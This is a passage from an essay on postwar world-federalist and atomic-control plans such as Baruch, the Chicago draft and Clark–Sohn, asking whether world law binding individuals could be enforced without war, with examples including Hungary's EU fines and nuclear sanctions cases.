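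American policy took up part of this in June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere, an idea that Baruch took from the earlier Acheson–Lilienthal report. He added penalties. Governments would fix them in advance for a short list of offences:

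- having or using an atomic bomb;
- having or separating material fit for one;
- seizing the authority's plants;
- deliberately interfering with its work;
- running a dangerous project without its licence or against the licence's terms.

A government or a gang could commit any of these offences. Baruch also mentioned that the United Nations could make individuals responsible on the principles of the Nuremberg trial, where an Allied court was then trying German leaders. But he proposed no court for atomic offences. He focused mainly on abolishing the veto for violators, which matters only in the Security Council, a body that deals with states. The list of offences thus left room for individual liability, but enforcement was mainly collective. Without a veto, the other powers could have voted to punish the Soviet Union, but they would then have had to fight it. The Soviet Union rejected the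 plan.

Baruch was more specific about inspection than the federalists had been. The authority's staff would have free access to mines, plants and materials, and because the authority would run the dangerous plants itself, much of its knowledge would come from its own employees. Whom to punish was becoming a separate question from what to inspect, since the law could hold a person liable for offences involving plutonium while most inspectors stayed at the reactor.

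The world federalists again made individual liability central. Delegates from several countries met at Montreux, Switzerland, in August 1947 to launch the World Movement for World Federal Government, and their declaration called for world law that applied directly to the individual, "whoever or wherever he may be". The federation would have its own armed forces and would own and control atomic development, while nations would keep only the forces they needed for internal policing. The delegates also wanted the federation to raise revenue directly, independently of state taxes, a power Congress had lacked under the Articles of Confederation.

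The Montreux programme answers three of the questions clearly. The law would bind individuals, courts would punish them, and the federation would enforce its own law. But the programme was a statement of principles about a page long, and the delegates did not work out how a federation officer would enter a country that wanted to keep him out. They relied on national disarmament for that, much as *Union Now* had.

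### A constitution from Chicago

A committee of eleven scholars, led by Robert Hutchins of the University of Chicago, then wrote out what such a federation might look like. The Chicago draft appeared in 1948. In a preface that Ayusawa reprints, the committee wrote that the circumstances for a world republic did not exist, and that the most important one missing was the willingness of Russia, "but not of Russia alone", to give up sovereignty. It hoped that a concrete design would at least make the idea look less absurd.

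The draft begins with the nations surrendering their arms to a Federal Republic of the World. Every three years voters would elect one delegate per million people to a Federal Convention, where delegates would vote as individuals, not as national blocs. The convention would choose a president and a world council of 99 members to make the laws. Those laws would bind both communities and individuals, a mixture the Chicago scholars accepted, as Madison had in 1788. A Grand Tribunal of sixty justices and a Supreme Court of seven would judge cases, and no court could impose the death penalty.

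Two other offices in the Chicago scholars' plan address an old worry about federal power, which Brutus had expressed as a fear of federal officers in the cellar and the bedroom. The Chamber of Guardians would supervise the republic's armed forces. The Tribune of the People would defend individuals and groups when the world government itself violated or neglected their rights. People could complain to the Tribune, who would have standing to argue their cases before the republic. Ayusawa describes the Tribune as a sort of world attorney.

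He might have needed the help, because the republic would have governed far more than weapons. In the preamble, the committee traces both war and injustice to the "competitive anarchy of the national states", and it meant to cure both. Its declaration of rights covers want and discrimination, and treats land, water, air and energy as the common property of mankind. A government that enforces laws on all those subjects against individuals has to know a great deal about them. The Chicago republic would therefore have watched people more widely than the bodies proposed in any of the narrower plans, for reasons that have little to do with whether security law binds individuals or states. Madison's distinction between the operation of a power and its extent applies here, since the committee could have kept courts for individuals and dropped most of the subjects.

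### The Clark–Sohn plan

Two American lawyers did something close to that. Grenville Clark was an elderly practising lawyer who had initiated the American conscription law of 1940 and advised the Secretary of War during the Second World War. Louis Sohn, born in Poland, had worked as a legal officer for the United Nations and taught at Harvard. They began working together after meeting in October 1945. According to Ayusawa, they sent three thousand copies of an early version of their plan to people around the world and revised it based on hundreds of replies.

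The result, a book of more than 500 pages, came out in 1958. Clark and Sohn (1960) revised it in *World peace through world law*, and a 1966 edition offered two alternative plans. The original plan was a rewritten United Nations Charter, printed beside the existing one, with the reasons for each change given clause by clause. The alternative was a separate treaty to set up a disarmament and development organisation within the framework of the United Nations.

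Baratta, in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, a short account by a world federalist, calls the original a minimalist plan of world government, meant to abolish war rather than deal with every human problem. Its provisions were still extensive. Membership would be universal and compulsory. The world's people would elect the General Assembly, and an Executive Council of 17 members without a veto would replace the Security Council. Every nation would give up all its armed forces over ten years, leaving only a world peace force. The plan also included a development authority for poor countries and a revenue system.

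Clark used "world law" to mean law that courts and police could enforce, and like Hamilton he distinguished such law from exhortation. It would apply uniformly to all nations and all individuals, and would forbid the use or threat of violence in any international dispute.

Under the plan, a person commits an offence by violating the disarmament provisions. According to Partan's *Individual Responsibility under a Disarmament Agreement in American Law* (1965), the alternative treaty would let the organisation's General Conference define which "acts or omissions of individuals or private organizations" are violations for which they are personally responsible. The Conference could also make binding regulations on disarmament, nuclear energy and the use of outer space.

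This lets the law keep up with technology. If somebody discovers a new way to make bomb material, the conference can ban it without another treaty. But governments would be signing before they knew what their citizens could go to prison for. The reference to omissions would also let the conference punish people for failing to act. A plant manager might commit an offence by not keeping records of his plutonium, even if he diverted none of it.

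A United Nations inspection service, under an Inspector-General, would check each stage of disarmament. In the early years it would mostly count what governments had, such as soldiers, ships and bombers. As these were eliminated, it would have to shift from inspecting barracks to inspecting ordinary industry. It would then be looking for people making new weapons in secret, who could be working in a ministry or a rented warehouse.

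An Attorney-General of the United Nations would prosecute offenders in new regional courts. His civil police force, limited to 10,000 members in the revised-Charter plan, would investigate offences and arrest suspects. The world had about three billion people in 1960, so this limit allowed at most one officer for every 300,000 people, compared with the one per thousand that Streit had in mind. Such a force could follow up a tip or guard a prisoner, but it would be too small to patrol a country or watch its inhabitants, and it would normally need help from the local police.

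The small number is reassuring to anyone who fears a world police state. But it also means the plan has to rely on local police, and its greatest weakness is that they will help only when their government wants them to.

An annex to the Charter contains a bill of rights against the United Nations. It promises people accused under the disarmament provisions a fair trial, and it forbids trying someone twice for the same offence or punishing an act that was legal at the time. It also forbids unreasonable searches, which would limit inspectors' power to search homes. The annex is not meant to protect people from their own governments, which would have been unlikely to accept it if it were.

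A law that binds individuals can require them to do more than refrain from making weapons. Partan wondered whether individuals would be "pressed into international service, as it were", to make sure their own governments kept a disarmament agreement. The obvious form of such service would be a duty to report violations. He also asked whether people who took on such a duty would transfer their loyalty from their nation to some kind of world government.

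A duty to report would matter most in case A, where a scientist working on a secret stock is the person most likely to know about it. He may still fear his own police more than a distant court. Having citizens report violations can also reduce the need to monitor them, though people who have lived under governments that reward informers may not find this very reassuring.

### Two cases under the plan

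Case A begins when an inspector finds discrepancies in a reactor's records. The Attorney-General has his police investigate, then charges the minister and several scientists in a regional court. Rank does not protect the minister, and Baratta notes that even heads of government could stand trial. Up to this point nobody has accused the nation itself, and its citizens can live as usual.

The civil police then have to arrest him in his capital, where the national police take his orders. If the government hands him over, perhaps because his colleagues prefer to sacrifice him, the case ends in court, as Hamilton would have wished. If it refuses, the criminal case becomes a dispute with a nation. When a national government is directly or indirectly responsible for a serious violation, the General Assembly can order economic sanctions against the nation. In an extreme situation, the Assembly can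 send in the United Nations Peace Force. In an emergency, the Executive Council can do so, subject to the Assembly's immediate review.

Baratta says that trying government leaders "is exactly what happens in every well-organized state", but this comparison leaves out the arrest. A country that prosecutes its former president has its own police, who know their superiors will back them. In case A, the minister is still in office and the officers who come to arrest him are foreigners.

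The plan works better in case B, where a private maker builds up the stock and his government shields him. Under a law that bound only states, the United Nations would first have to show that the government knew, and the government would deny it. Under this plan, the Attorney-General can charge the maker and leave the question of what the government knew for later. To keep shielding him, the government would have to stop the United Nations' officers openly, as Hamilton argued in No. 16, which would prove its responsibility.

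A government that had been lazy or a little corrupt would probably give way at that point. One that had secretly wanted the stock all along would behave as in case A. (In case C, where the government would like to arrest the maker itself, the United Nations needs little coercion at all, and the difficulty is finding him.)

Timing is a problem whether the plan relies on courts or on its Peace Force. Courts are slow because they are careful, so a government that has begun to build bombs may finish them before the trial ends. The Peace Force can move faster, but it would then arrive before anyone has proved the charge, which is hard to reconcile with what the plan promises the accused.

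### The sanctions that remained

The plan therefore put criminal law first and kept coercion between nations in reserve. Sanctions could also be used to settle political disputes that the International Court of Justice could not. A World Equity Tribunal of fifteen people, elected for life, would recommend a solution, which would become binding if four-fifths of the Assembly approved it. The United Nations could then enforce it with economic and finally military measures, even against a nation that had harmed nobody and simply disliked the result.

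The Peace Force would have 200,000 to 600,000 full-time soldiers and a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million. Baratta expects it to fight no more often than a democratic state's army fights at home, since police powers would normally be enough.

Whether this breaks with Hamilton depends on what the soldiers do. He never claimed that a union could manage without force, and the framers let Congress use the militia against people who resisted its laws. Soldiers who clear a road so that officers can arrest a named minister are doing much the same. They may kill people, but their aim is to arrest the minister, and the fighting can stop once they have him.

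Economic sanctions are harder to reconcile with Hamilton's argument. They fall on a whole people, much like the blockade that Madison proposed in 1781 and the one that *Union Now* condemned in 1939. A strict follower of Hamilton would have dropped them. It is understandable that two practical lawyers kept them, because the alternative when a government refused to give up its minister was to invade or do nothing, and most people would rather try something in between. But Hamilton thought that exactly these measures would grow into war.

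The plan differs from his view most in its assumption about power. He and Madison had thought that force could work in the Dutch union only because Holland was more powerful than the other provinces. The world was a union of equals, at least among the great powers, but disarmament would have given the Peace Force the kind of dominance Holland had. Half a million soldiers would probably defeat a nation that had only policemen, so the threat of force might seldom have to be carried out.

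So individual liability completes Hamilton's argument for case B, and for case A whenever a government's own people will not fight for it. If they will fight, the plan depends on disarmament, which is a serious weakness because the government in case A has secretly failed to disarm. The Peace Force can still act if that government has only a few kilograms of plutonium, but a government that already has bombs may be able to deter the Peace Force, which brings back the problem Lippmann described. The plan therefore depends on inspectors finding the stock early, which they have to do whether the law binds persons or states.

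No government has tested any of this. The official American and Soviet disarmament proposals of 1962 left individuals to national law, as Partan points out, and neither country disarmed. Baratta blames the Cuban missile crisis, the assassination of President Kennedy and the Vietnam War for making people stop thinking about disarmament. The plans' design was probably also a cause. Each plan required the great powers to give up their armies before the courts could be sure of arresting anyone, but they would have wanted to see the courts work before disarming.

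| Plan | Whom it commands | Who is liable | Whom or what it watches | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streit, 1939 | Persons in member democracies | Persons, including state governors | People, through ordinary policing | Union courts, police and army |
| Reves, 1945 | Persons | Persons | Left open | A common authority, not designed |
| Lippmann, 1946 | Persons | Persons | Atomic activity, with few details | A common authority, not designed |
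| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Mainly states | States, and possibly persons | Mines, plants and materials | The atomic authority, then the great powers without a veto |
| Montreux, 1947 | Persons, with disarmament of states | Persons | Atomic development, which the federation owns | Federal courts and armed forces |
| Chicago draft, 1948 | Persons and communities | Persons and communities | Anything within its very wide powers | World courts, police and armed forces |
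| Clark–Sohn, 1958–1966 | Persons and states | Persons first, then nations | Armed forces, then industry and secret arms-making | Regional courts and civil police, then sanctions and the Peace Force |

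## Whether governments can be made to obey without war

Hamilton claimed that only an army can carry out a court's sentence against a state, and the world-law plans mostly assume this. But governments often lose cases in their own courts, and they usually do what the judges order even though the government controls the army.

### Judges without soldiers

In "Bringing Law to Bear on Governments" (1961), the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher argued that the Supreme Court has no more physical power over the American government than the International Court of Justice has. Yet when the Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no power to seize America's steel mills, which he had done to prevent a strike during the Korean War, he gave them back. Similarly, when a citizen wins damages against the United States, nobody can force Congress to vote the money, but it normally does.

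If he was right, Hamilton was wrong about which laws can be enforced without war. The constitution Hamilton was defending contains many rules that bind the government itself, and nobody has a larger army than the government to enforce them.

Parrillo, in *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, calls the American federal government's compliance with court orders "imperfect and fraught". He also finds that judges commonly hold agencies in contempt without penalizing them, and that this often seems to work anyway because officials find being held in contempt shameful.

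A government can also obey a court on a point that matters little to it and still get most of what it wanted. Georgia imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living on Cherokee land without the state's permission, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, Georgia repealed the law that December and freed Worcester in January, but it went on seizing Cherokee land. In 1838 the United States drove the Cherokee west, and thousands died.

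Fisher later sounded less hopeful. In *International Law*, an article written after 1975, he observed that few statesmen still talked about peace through law as they had just after the Second World War. When Cambodian forces seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, the American government responded without mentioning its duty under the United Nations Charter to try peaceful means before force.

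### Why a government obeys when nobody can force it

Truman had to deal with Congress, the press and the voters, most of whom saw the Supreme Court as their own court. A world court would have much less such support. So it matters why governments obey their own courts, and whether the same reasons apply between nations.

In *Law for States*, the American law professors Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) class constitutional law and international law together as law for states, as distinct from the ordinary law that a state enforces on its people. They argue that constitutional law has much the same defects as international law, which sceptics say has no legislature, no enforcer and no authority over sovereign nations. Madison recognised one of these defects in 1788, when he told Jefferson that majorities in every state had repeatedly violated their bills of rights, which he called "parchment barriers".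 He hoped that the constitution would enforce itself because the officials in each branch would guard their own power against the others. He was therefore relying on a law that no army would enforce to restrain his own government, although he thought a sovereignty over sovereigns was a contradiction in terms.

Governments sometimes obey a law simply because it forbids only what they didn't want to do. Many countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, neither wanted to build a bomb nor had the means. Likewise, the US Supreme Court has seldom opposed a determined national majority, and its resistance to President Roosevelt's New Deal nearly destroyed the Court.

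But governments also obey some rules that put them at a disadvantage. In the United States, popular presidents leave office after two terms, and large states accept a Senate in which small states have equal votes. Goldsmith and Levinson collect several explanations for this from political science, and most of them also apply to treaties.

One is that the parties will go on dealing with each other. Democrats in power may leave Republican speech alone because they expect the same treatment when they lose. In a made-up example, two governments each gain 3 a year as long as both keep a treaty. A government that cheats gains 5 in the first year, but then the other stops cooperating and both get 1 a year. If each government values next year's gains at a fraction *d* of this year's, the two policies are worth:

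- keeping the treaty: 3 / (1 − *d*)
- cheating: 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*)

Keeping the treaty is at least as good as cheating if *d* is one half or more, so a government that cares moderately about the future will keep it without being forced. If cheating would stay hidden for three years, a government that cheats gets 5 in each of them, and *d* has to be at least about 0.8. Inspection therefore helps even if the inspectors can't punish anyone.

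The model also gives a reason to worry about nuclear weapons. Suppose that the cheating produces a bomb and other governments are then too frightened to stop cooperating. The cheat gets 5 in the first year and still gets 3 a year afterwards. It does better by cheating no matter how much it cares about the future. (Fisher would have treated such sums with caution. *Getting to Peace* (2016), a study of his scholarship, describes how he worked with game theorists but denied that their models describe how people actually behave.)

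Another explanation is coordination. Most politicians would rather live under an imperfect constitution than fight over a new one, and when a court rules, everyone learns at the same time who has broken the constitution. Rival groups that would each resist a lawless government can then resist together. A party that may lose the next election also has reason to want independent judges as insurance, so it puts up with rulings against itself while it is in power.

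These explanations all assume that governments calculate whether to obey. Goldsmith and Levinson also describe theories in which law changes what governments want. Officials may obey because they think the rule is legitimate, or because living under such rules has formed their idea of what a proper state does. This may well explain Truman's obedience better than any calculation, but legitimacy takes a long time to build, and a new world authority would start with little of it.

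Goldsmith and Levinson do not claim that any of this works well, and they expect it to work worse between nations than within one. Nations have more varied interests and values, which makes it harder to agree on what counts as a violation and how to respond. They also concede that international law often reflects the interests of powerful states. For example, the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons let the existing nuclear powers keep theirs.

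In the book *Law for Leviathan*, which develops the article's argument, Levinson (2024) puts more weight on the state as a peculiar legal subject. He argues that regulating states requires different models of behaviour, moral standards and techniques from those used for ordinary people. This partly concedes Hamilton's point that bodies of men behave differently from individuals, but Levinson wants better ways of making laws for states, whereas Hamilton concluded that one should stop making them.

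It also makes the comparison with Truman less reassuring. Shame works on officials, who can feel it, but a state can't.

The podcast *Constitutional Law, International Law, and the State* (Goldsmith, Levinson and Patja, 2024) compares Madison's plan for branches that check one another with the balance of power among nations. The comparison is awkward for a security law, because nations balance one another largely with weapons, which disarmament would remove.

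### Shutting the violator out

Hamilton recognised only two ways to penalise disobedience, courts and armies. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) describe a third, which is to deny the disobedient "the benefits of social cooperation and membership". They call this outcasting. Medieval Iceland had courts but no king or police. When a court outlawed a man, his neighbours enforced the sentence mainly by refusing to deal with him.

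Yale law professors Hathaway and Shapiro find the same method throughout international law. If a member of the World Trade Organization breaks its rules, the organisation's judges can allow the injured country to raise trade barriers in return. The World Health Organization can suspend the vote of a member that doesn't pay its dues. Similarly, when an American state fails to enforce a federal programme, the federal government usually withholds money rather than sending the army.

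A weapons law is hard to enforce by withholding its benefits from violators, because its main benefit is safety, and nobody can easily make one country less safe without endangering its neighbours. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had the same difficulty. Its members couldn't sensibly punish a polluter by polluting more, and they couldn't exclude it from the ozone layer's protection. The treaty therefore restricts trade. Members may trade the controlled chemicals only with one another, and can suspend a violator's trading rights. A plutonium law could restrict trade in reactor fuel in the same way, so that a government with a secret plutonium stock would put its electricity supply at risk.

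Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting works only where there is cooperation to withdraw. When they were writing, Burma was already so isolated that other countries had little left to take away. They also acknowledge that outcasting favours strong states. In a dispute over internet gambling, a WTO arbitrator allowed the small island state of Antigua and Barbuda to suspend obligations to the United States worth $21 million a year. Antigua had not used this right by 2011, probably in part because it got 58 percent of its imports from the United States in 2007.

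Outcasting is non-violent, so whether it works depends on who has to act. A boycott requires only that other countries stop trading. An order to keep a substandard ship in port requires the crew to obey, and if the crew sails anyway, someone has to stop the ship by force. A ban on selling reactor parts is like a boycott, but an order to give up plutonium that a government already has is like the order to the ship, because other countries can refuse to supply more but can't recover the existing plutonium that way.

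### A million euros a day

The European Union has gone further than most treaty bodies in penalising its own members, and has done so without an army. The European Commission, the Union's executive, first takes a member state to the Court of Justice, which can declare that the state has broken European law. If the state still doesn't comply, the Commission can return to the Court and ask it to impose a lump sum, a daily payment until the breach ends, or both.

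The Commission calculates the daily payment it proposes by multiplying a flat rate by a score for seriousness (1 to 20), a score for duration (1 to 3) and a factor for the country's ability to pay. With round figures for a smallish member, that might be:

€3,000 × 10 × 2 × 0.5 = €30,000 a day

With the highest scores for seriousness and duration, the same country would pay €90,000 a day. But the Court may ignore the proposed amount, and it fined Hungary far more than was proposed.

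In 2020 the Court ruled that Hungary was breaking the Union's asylum law by making it almost impossible to apply for asylum and by removing migrants illegally. Viktor Orbán's government changed little. On 13 June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each day of delay. TRT World's *EU's top court fines Hungary $216M for not following asylum laws* quotes the judges' reason, "an unprecedented and exceptionally serious breach of EU law".

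Hungary did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from European funds due to Hungary. In June 2026 *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel*, an article in the Hungarian daily Népszava, put the total at €930 million, made up of the lump sum and two years of daily payments. Hamilton's third premise is that collecting a debt from a state requires soldiers. The Commission needed none, because the Union owed Hungary more than Hungary owed the Union. The American Congress of the 1780s had no such advantage, since it was asking the states for money and paid them little that it could withhold.

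Collecting the fine does not make Hungary obey, however. For two years Orbán's government let the fine grow and kept its asylum rules. Hungary has about nine and a half million people, so a fine of a million euros a day comes to roughly ten cents per person per day. A government that thinks its border policy wins elections may be willing to pay that.

Orbán lost power in the 2026 election, but the fine continued. *Migration* (2026), an article in the pro-Orbán daily Magyar Nemzet, pointed out that the obligation rests on the country, whoever governs it, and that the Commission can't change what the Court has ordered. Hungarians who voted against Orbán are therefore still paying for his policy, the kind of result George Mason disliked about punishing states.

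The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, wanted to end the fine but keep the border fence and the laws that support it. In September 2026, according to Világgazdaság's *Itt a válasz Brüsszelből* (2026), he asked other European governments for help and said his government was looking for a legal solution, since nobody could simply suspend the judgment. The Commission's spokesman answered that Hungary and the Court had to work out what could be done. Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026) suggested letting emergency migration laws lapse. On 2 December, Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026) reported that the government was hopeful, but the fine was still in place. If the daily payment had run without a break, the total had reached about €1.1 billion by then.

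Larger sums may have had more effect. Világgazdaság also mentions that the Commission released roughly €10 billion of European money only after Hungary carried out agreed reforms. Even that success is disputed, because the European Parliament sued the Commission for releasing the money.

The Hungarian case therefore refutes Hamilton's claim about execution, at least for a debt owed by a state that is also owed money. It is much weaker evidence against his claim that a state can disobey. But the six-year dispute had not brought Hungary and the Union close to fighting, and Hungary had not left. That result is tolerable for asylum law, because the Union can wait, as a weapons authority could not, for a government to change its mind or for voters to replace it.

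### Weapons programmes under pressure

Pressure short of war has a poor record against governments determined to have nuclear weapons. The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its nuclear programme. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington soon resumed the aid because it needed Pakistan's help there. It cut aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left. Pakistan tested its bombs in May 1998. More sanctions followed, and in 2001 Washington lifted most of them because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan again. Hathaway and Shapiro's remark that a valuable member is hard to shut out applies here, even though Pakistan was much weaker than the United States.

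By contrast, other states had little they could withhold from North Korea. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week. North Korea tested five more bombs, the last in September 2017. By the end of that year the Council had banned its coal exports and capped its fuel imports, but North Korea kept its weapons. In 2024 Russia, which by then was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel monitoring the sanctions.

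South Africa is one of Hathaway and Shapiro's main examples of outcasting. The Security Council called for a voluntary arms embargo over apartheid in 1963 and made it compulsory in 1977. The 1977 resolution also forbade other countries to help South Africa make nuclear weapons. Isolation did not stop South Africa from building six bombs, most of them in the 1980s. It dismantled them around 1990, when the Cold War was ending and the government was preparing to give up white rule. Isolation probably contributed to both decisions.

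The record with Iran is more mixed. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006 to make it stop enriching uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, if enriched far enough, a bomb. Iran instead went from a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 19,000 by 2013. Much harsher sanctions on its oil and banks came in 2012, and in 2015 it accepted strict limits and close inspection in exchange for relief. So pressure did achieve something, but as part of a bargain. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites, which fits Hamilton's argument that laws binding only states end up being enforced by war.

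Pressure also succeeded in some cases. In 1976 the United States pressed South Korea into dropping its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, and in 1988 it pressed Taiwan into closing its weapons programme. Neither had a bomb yet, and both relied on the United States to protect them from a dangerous neighbour, so defying it would have lost them more security than a bomb was likely to bring. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003 after a decade of sanctions, though the American invasion of Iraq that spring makes it hard to say how much the sanctions contributed.

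Counting successes and failures would be misleading, because governments that expect to lose a great deal may never start a nuclear weapons programme, and nobody records those cases. But a security law has to deal with the governments that do start one, and the determined ones have usually got a bomb or come very close.

### What this means for a secret stock

Pressure seems to work when a government values what others can withhold, when its breach is slow enough for pressure to build, and when it gains only modestly by disobeying. Georgia could easily release a missionary because it gained little by holding him. Hungary met most of these conditions but still held out for years.

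In case A, where the government itself is building up the stock, a government in South Korea's position would lose a great deal by losing membership, but one in North Korea's would not. The drafters of a world law could give governments more to lose by tying benefits such as reactor fuel or access to markets to the law, and by requiring every member to withdraw them together from a violator. They would have to do this before anyone cheats, since a country that has been outside the system for decades has learned to live without it.

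Slow enforcement is a bigger problem. Hungary had still not complied six years after the Court of Justice's first ruling. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check civilian nuclear plants, assumes that a government with plutonium metal could turn it into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. Building up the stock of plutonium takes much longer, often years, and sanctions could work in that time if inspectors noticed early. But as Streit argued about Italy, a government that expects slow sanctions has a reason to hurry.

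The gain from cheating is also large. The rulers of a weak state may think that only a bomb will prevent an invasion. No fine that leaves the population alive can outweigh that. A finished bomb also makes other governments more reluctant to punish them, as in the model where the cheat keeps its 3 a year.

Koplow (2016), in *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat*, accepts this conclusion for a treaty that would abolish nuclear weapons. He argues that the last resort against a state that cheats has to be a military strike on its weapons facilities, and that governments can't safely disarm if one of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto the strike. He proposes that the treaty create a new body without a veto, as Baruch had wanted in 1946. The United Nations Charter is a legal obstacle because it overrides other treaties and forbids most uses of force without the Council's approval.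 Koplow thinks the treaty's members could get around this by consenting in advance to force against themselves, though he calls it a close case.

Koplow's strike would be narrower than the wars Hamilton feared, since it would target a plant rather than a people. It might stay that narrow against a government with a few kilograms of plutonium and no finished weapon. But the planes would have to cross a border, and the government might shoot back. If it had already hidden a bomb elsewhere, the members might decide not to send the planes.

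## Whether individuals can be reached when their government protects them

The strongest objection to a security law that binds individuals is that their government can protect them from arrest. Koplow's planes would cross a border to destroy a plutonium plant. A police officer sent to arrest the minister who ordered the plant would have to cross the same border and might face the same army. A court can issue a warrant, but inside the minister's own country only the people who command the police can reliably arrest him. If they refuse, an outside authority has to overcome them first, which brings back the war Hamilton wanted to avoid, even though the charge is against one man rather than a nation.

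Hamilton answered that a state can ignore a law much more easily than it can openly obstruct one. His argument depends on judges and ordinary citizens deserting a state government that obstructs the union's officers. *The Federalist 16* makes an exception for "a tyrannical exercise" of the union's authority, which state leaders could resist with less danger to themselves. A government that protects its minister will call his arrest tyranny. Much therefore depends on whether its officials and citizens actually side with it when officers come for someone it protects.

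### Why critics expected people to side with their own government

Some doubters accepted most of the federalist argument. In 1946 Leland Goodrich, an American political scientist who had served on the staff of the conference that founded the United Nations, agreed that a world authority would need its own police, courts and taxes. He wrote in *The Amount of World Organization Necessary and Possible* that the authority's effectiveness would be "directly proportional to its success in by-passing states". He thought world government was probably the only reasonably certain way to prevent atomic war, but he warned that civil war would still be possible and could be very bloody.

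Goodrich also doubted that a world authority could confine itself to atomic energy. Its inspectors would need a force behind them, which would require recruits and taxes. Because atomic safety depends on preventing war, the authority would also need a say in the economic and political quarrels that cause wars. If he was right, Madison's distinction between how a power operates and how far it extends would be hard to maintain in practice. An authority limited to atomic energy would be too weak to make contested arrests, but expanding its powers would give people more reasons to resist it.

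Time's *Freedom from Attack* objected that the American union, the federalists' favourite example, had needed "a bloody Civil War" to convince some states that the nation was more sovereign than they were. It added that planners of world governments too often overlooked this.

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, tried to explain why people would side with their own government. Niebuhr (1942) had already divided the planners of the postwar peace into idealists and realists, and had criticised the idealists for taking a central pool of power for granted. Lovin, in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, quotes a 1946 essay in which Niebuhr wrote that all human communities had "a long history of organic cohesion" before they consciously set about changing or extending it, a history that the idea of a founding contract hides. Niebuhr added that much of the enthusiasm for world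 government was openly anti-Russian, even though that government was supposed to include Russia.

Niebuhr's fullest statement is "The Illusion of World Government", published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1949. It argues that people cannot create a government simply by decreeing one, and that a government can do only a limited amount to turn its subjects into a community. Niebuhr thought police power comes from a community that already exists, because most people obey the law when they regard it as their own, which leaves the police with only a few to coerce. On his reading, the Americans of 1787 were improving a union that a war against a common enemy had already made. He knew of many peoples who had formed a community because they feared someone else, but none who had done so because they feared one another, which is the kind of fear the atomic bomb creates.

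Applied to case A, Niebuhr's argument is that if the policeman outside the ministry thinks of the world court as his own, he will arrest the minister, but no draft constitution can make him think of it that way.

Arrests may require much less fellow feeling than Niebuhr supposed. In an essay in VQR, an American quarterly, a writer who had long sided with the "Niebuhrians" begins to doubt one of their assumptions. The writer suspects that real community exists only in small groups, such as a village or a college, and hesitates to call even New York or London a community. The essay draws no conclusion about policing, but New York's police arrest people every day in a city of strangers. Arrests do, however, require a police force that answers to the same authority as the court.

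Inis Claude, an American scholar of international organisation, made an objection that does not depend on Niebuhr's view of community. In *Power and International Relations* (1962), he argued that the world federalists had misunderstood how governments keep the peace at home. Police can deal with lone criminals, as the federalists pictured, but the serious threats to a country's peace come from large groups such as regions, classes and religions. To avoid civil war, a government has to bargain with these groups, which is mostly a job for politicians. If it cannot satisfy them, civil war may follow even if its laws bind individuals. Streit's odds of 299,999,999 to 1 do not account for such groups.

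Louis Sohn, who co-wrote the Clark–Sohn plan, later conceded part of this. In his introduction to *A Common Sense Guide to World Peace* by the former Nuremberg prosecutor Ferencz (1985), Sohn wrote that as long as nations are heavily armed, no international force can keep the peace "except perhaps against some ministates", and then only if no major power objects. This was consistent with his own plan, which had assumed disarmament.

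An authority strong enough to seize any minister anywhere could also become tyrannical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces this worry to Immanuel Kant, who feared that a universal monarchy would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy, because laws lose force as a government extends its range. Later critics added that resistance to such a tyranny could cause endless civil wars. These dangers might give people a reason to shield their officials from an authority that powerful.

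### South Carolina, the Confederacy and Little Rock

The United States has had the kind of law Hamilton wanted since 1789, and state governments have openly defied it several times.

In November 1832 a convention in South Carolina declared two federal tariffs void and forbade anyone to collect them in the state after 1 February 1833. The convention targeted the people Hamilton had counted on. It required state officials, and jurors in cases about its decision, to swear to enforce that decision, and it barred appeals to the United States Supreme Court. It also threatened that South Carolina would secede if the federal government used force.

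President Andrew Jackson replied that "disunion by armed force is treason", a crime for which courts try individuals. He also prepared to collect duties at the forts in Charleston harbour before ships could land their cargoes, so that federal officers could deal with each merchant without going through the city. On 2 March 1833 he signed one act authorising military force and another lowering the tariff. South Carolina withdrew its ordinance that month and, to save face, nullified the act on force.

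Hamilton's prediction was fairly accurate here. About two in five of the state's voters had supported the unionist side in the autumn elections, some unionists drilled as a militia, and no other state joined the defiance. Even the judges eventually split. In 1834 the state's highest court struck down a loyalty oath that arose from the crisis, and the legislature abolished the court the following year. But the lower tariff gave South Carolina much of what it wanted, which was the kind of bargain with a group that Claude described. Nobody knows whether the unionists would have fought for Jackson without that bargain.

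After Abraham Lincoln's election in 1860, the federal judge in Charleston, the prosecutor and the marshal, all South Carolinians, resigned. Federal law still bound every person in the state, but President Buchanan told Congress in December that he could not enforce it through the courts there because none of these officers remained.

Lincoln formally kept to Hamilton's theory. When he called up the militia in April 1861, he described his opponents as "combinations too powerful to be suppressed by the ordinary course of judicial proceedings". He held that they were individuals and that no state had left the union. More than 600,000 soldiers died in the war that followed.

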